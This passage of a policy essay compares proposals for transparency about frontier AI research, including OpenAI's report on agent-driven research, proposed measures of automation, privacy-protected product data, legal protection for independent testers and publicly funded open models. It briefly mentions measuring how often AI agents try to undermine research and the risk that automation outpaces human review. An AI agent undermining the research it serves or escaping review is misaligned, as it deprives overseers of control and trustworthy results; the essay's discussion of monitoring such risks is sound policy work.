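OpenAI has already tried a modest form of disclosure. Its *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, describes how much of the company's AI research now involves AI agents. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than \$600 of computing a day, and the top tenth of users used more than \$7,000.

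More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because it might have had dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the lost capacity. This finding would be especially useful to a legislator who wanted to slow down a particular model, because a limit on one model may simply move the research to another.

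These reports reveal almost nothing about how to build a model, which is also their main weakness. OpenAI published this one days after the leak about Astra's design, and it does not describe that design. No outsider checked the results, and the company chose the measures itself, counted support staff as "researchers", and had an AI judge whether many of the tasks had succeeded.

A common list of measures would make it harder for companies to choose flattering ones. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14, including how researchers spend their time, what AI agents have permission to do, and how often agents try to undermine the research. They are most concerned about what they call the oversight gap:

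$$\text{oversight gap} = \text{oversight needed} - \text{oversight achieved}.$$

Automation could widen the gap if agents produce more work than people can review, or narrow it if the agents free people to do more checking. No single measure can show which is happening, but it would be a bad sign if a company let AI make more high-stakes decisions while reviewers were finding more defects in its work.

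Chan and colleagues would let governments collect some of the more sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Totals protect trade secrets but could hide one reckless company among several careful ones. Outsiders could estimate some of the other figures, such as the number of researchers, from public sources.

People disagree about whether such reports should be compulsory. In August 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended that companies voluntarily publish figures on their models' abilities, their use of computing power and their automation of research. It would reserve legal requirements for subjects such as risk management and incidents. IFP thinks most leading companies in America and China already know the general technical facts, so publishing them would do little to change who is ahead. OpenAI goes further, saying that it and other companies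 should have to track their progress publicly.

Mandatory disclosure seems better for any figure that might embarrass a company. But the figures also need to affect what companies do. As *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed a level of automation at which it would limit its research, and none of the published measures covers whether staff still understand what they are building.

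### Data from products in use

Companies hold nearly all the evidence about harms that appear after an AI system is released. Academics who get some of this evidence by working with a company often need the company's approval to publish.

Strauss and colleagues propose that companies running high-risk applications provide records of events, traces of how their systems handled them, and basic facts about each version of the model. Verified academics could see limited samples of this data. Accredited auditors could see more if they signed non-disclosure agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed.

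Conversations with chatbots can be extremely private, so the proposal relies partly on differential privacy, a way of adding random noise to data. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of records that differ only in whether they include one particular person. A method $M$ of answering questions about the data is differentially private if, for every possible set of answers $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

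When $\varepsilon$ is small, the answers are almost equally likely whether or not the person is in the data, so nobody can learn much about that person. A small $\varepsilon$ also makes the answers less accurate. For a simple count with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the standard method adds an error of about 14 in either direction. This error hardly matters if 5,000 people asked for medical advice, but if 10 people became dangerously attached to a chatbot, the published count could easily be 0 or 24.

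Academics could therefore use the protected data to study common problems, while auditors would probably have to investigate the rare and serious ones. They would learn a lot about present harms but very little about which model the company planned to build next.

Companies also fear that the data would help people sue them. Strauss and colleagues would give companies some protection from liability, and compare this to American law that requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them when they do so in good faith. The comparison fits liability better than openness, because the law also forbids banks to reveal that a report exists. Legislators would also have to make sure that a company couldn't escape responsibility for a harm just by including it in the data.

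### Protection for independent testers

Outsiders can learn something about an AI company's products by testing them, even without data from the company. However, a tester who tries to get past a model's safeguards may break the terms of use, lose their account or risk a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues want legal protection, known as a safe harbour, for researchers who investigate AI systems, with penalties for people who abuse that protection.

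A company could promise not to sue or ban anyone who tested its models in good faith, followed published rules and reported dangerous flaws privately before making them public. The company would face only some embarrassment and the work of telling researchers from criminals. A law could give testers more security, because a company can withdraw its promise, and the promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems the test affects.

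The protection would be particularly useful when a company has avoided a test for fear of the result, since somebody else could run the test. It wouldn't help anyone test a model that the company uses only internally.

### Public computing and fully open models

Governments and foundations can also pay for research that is open from the start. In the Stanford HAI article, James Landay, one of the institute's directors, argues that universities should build and study advanced models themselves. They can work on longer timescales than companies and on questions that will never earn money. He wants them to release the weights, code, tools and training data, or at least an account of the data that others can audit.

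With models like these, academics could study how the choice of data shapes a model's cultural assumptions, or train one version with readable reasoning and one with unreadable reasoning to test whether the second is harder to monitor. Legislators could have that evidence before any company made its decision, but they still wouldn't know from it what the companies were doing.

Landay's argument does not include a budget. Brookings mentions a 2023 plan for the National AI Research Resource, which would have given American academics computing power, data and other help worth \$2.6 billion over six years. By comparison, Google spent about \$1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019.

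One year's share of that plan would buy about 217 million chip-hours at \$2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, so the money could pay for about 100 training runs of that size. Such a programme could produce useful open models, but it could not keep up with the frontier, because the same money would have to cover data, staff, failed experiments and the needs of thousands of other academics. Canada's national computing service was able to meet only 20% of academics' demand for the chips used in AI.

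A researcher told the news site Semafor in 2024 that without large-scale public computing, a very narrow set of people would hold many insights that were hard to publish. Public funding for computing would reduce that problem without forcing any company to reveal its secrets. The strongest objection is that anyone could download the resulting models, remove their safeguards and misuse them.

The most ambitious proposals for openness conflict with each other. The AI Futures Project would publish the methods but keep the weights secret, and would even ban open-weight models, while Landay wants universities to release both methods and weights.

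### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What becomes public | When | Who checks it | Cost to developers | Objections it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all methods, code and experiments | At once | Two governments and the public | Very high | Much of the racing objection |
| Filtered transparency | Approved reports | After both sides agree | Auditors on the site | High | Misuse and rivalry, in part |
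| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing about the research | Never | Auditors confined to the site | Very high | Misuse and rivalry, if it works |
| Sharing internal models with competitors | Nothing directly | When internal use begins | Competitors' researchers | High | Racing, in part |
| Delayed publication | Training methods | After a set time | Anyone, with inspections for missing papers | Moderate, and lower with a longer delay | Rivalry and lost profits, in part |
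| Safety findings only | Safety methods and test results | When ready | Other researchers and a reviewer for disputed cases | Low | Rivalry, lost profits and most misuse |
| Reports on automated research | Figures on AI's part in research | Regularly | Nobody yet; an auditor or regulator could | Low | Nearly all, because methods stay secret |
| Access to data from products | Studies of real use | After release | Academics, auditors and regulators | Moderate, with a risk of lawsuits | Misuse and rivalry, mostly |
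| Protection for testers | Independent test results | After release | Other testers | Low | Companies avoiding embarrassing tests |
| Public computing and open models | Everything about the models it pays for | During the work and at release | Anyone | More competition | Lost secrets and profits |

Of these proposals, only total research transparency would reliably show the public a company's next design while the company was still testing it. Auditors' reports might do so under filtered transparency if both governments agreed. The less demanding proposals mostly reveal risks, results or the pace of research. A rule that companies must announce major design choices in general terms would provide much of the missing information about designs, and legislators could add it to the requirements for regular reports on automated research with little extra work.

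### Who could adopt them

A company could immediately begin publishing safety findings, reporting on automation, releasing papers after a delay, or promising not to sue testers. It could also share some of its product data with academics, though privacy law would limit how. A company would probably do only the parts that suited it and stop when they became inconvenient. Several companies could make a joint commitment, which would reduce the fear of helping a competitor and getting nothing in return.

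A funder can pay for computing, fully open models and independent tests without AI companies' permission. It could also require the researchers it supports to publish, but it has no power over a company that doesn't need its money.

A legislature could require every large developer it can regulate to follow any of the more modest proposals, including the one to share internal models with competitors. It would also need to pay for people who can check the results. IFP suggests giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, at least \$84 million a year and letting it station staff inside companies.

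As the AI Futures Project designed them, total research transparency, filtered transparency and algorithmic security would need an agreement between the United States and China, because auditors from both countries have to be inside the same sites. One country could impose a version of any of them on its own companies, but total research transparency would then reveal its methods to foreign competitors that had no duty to publish theirs.
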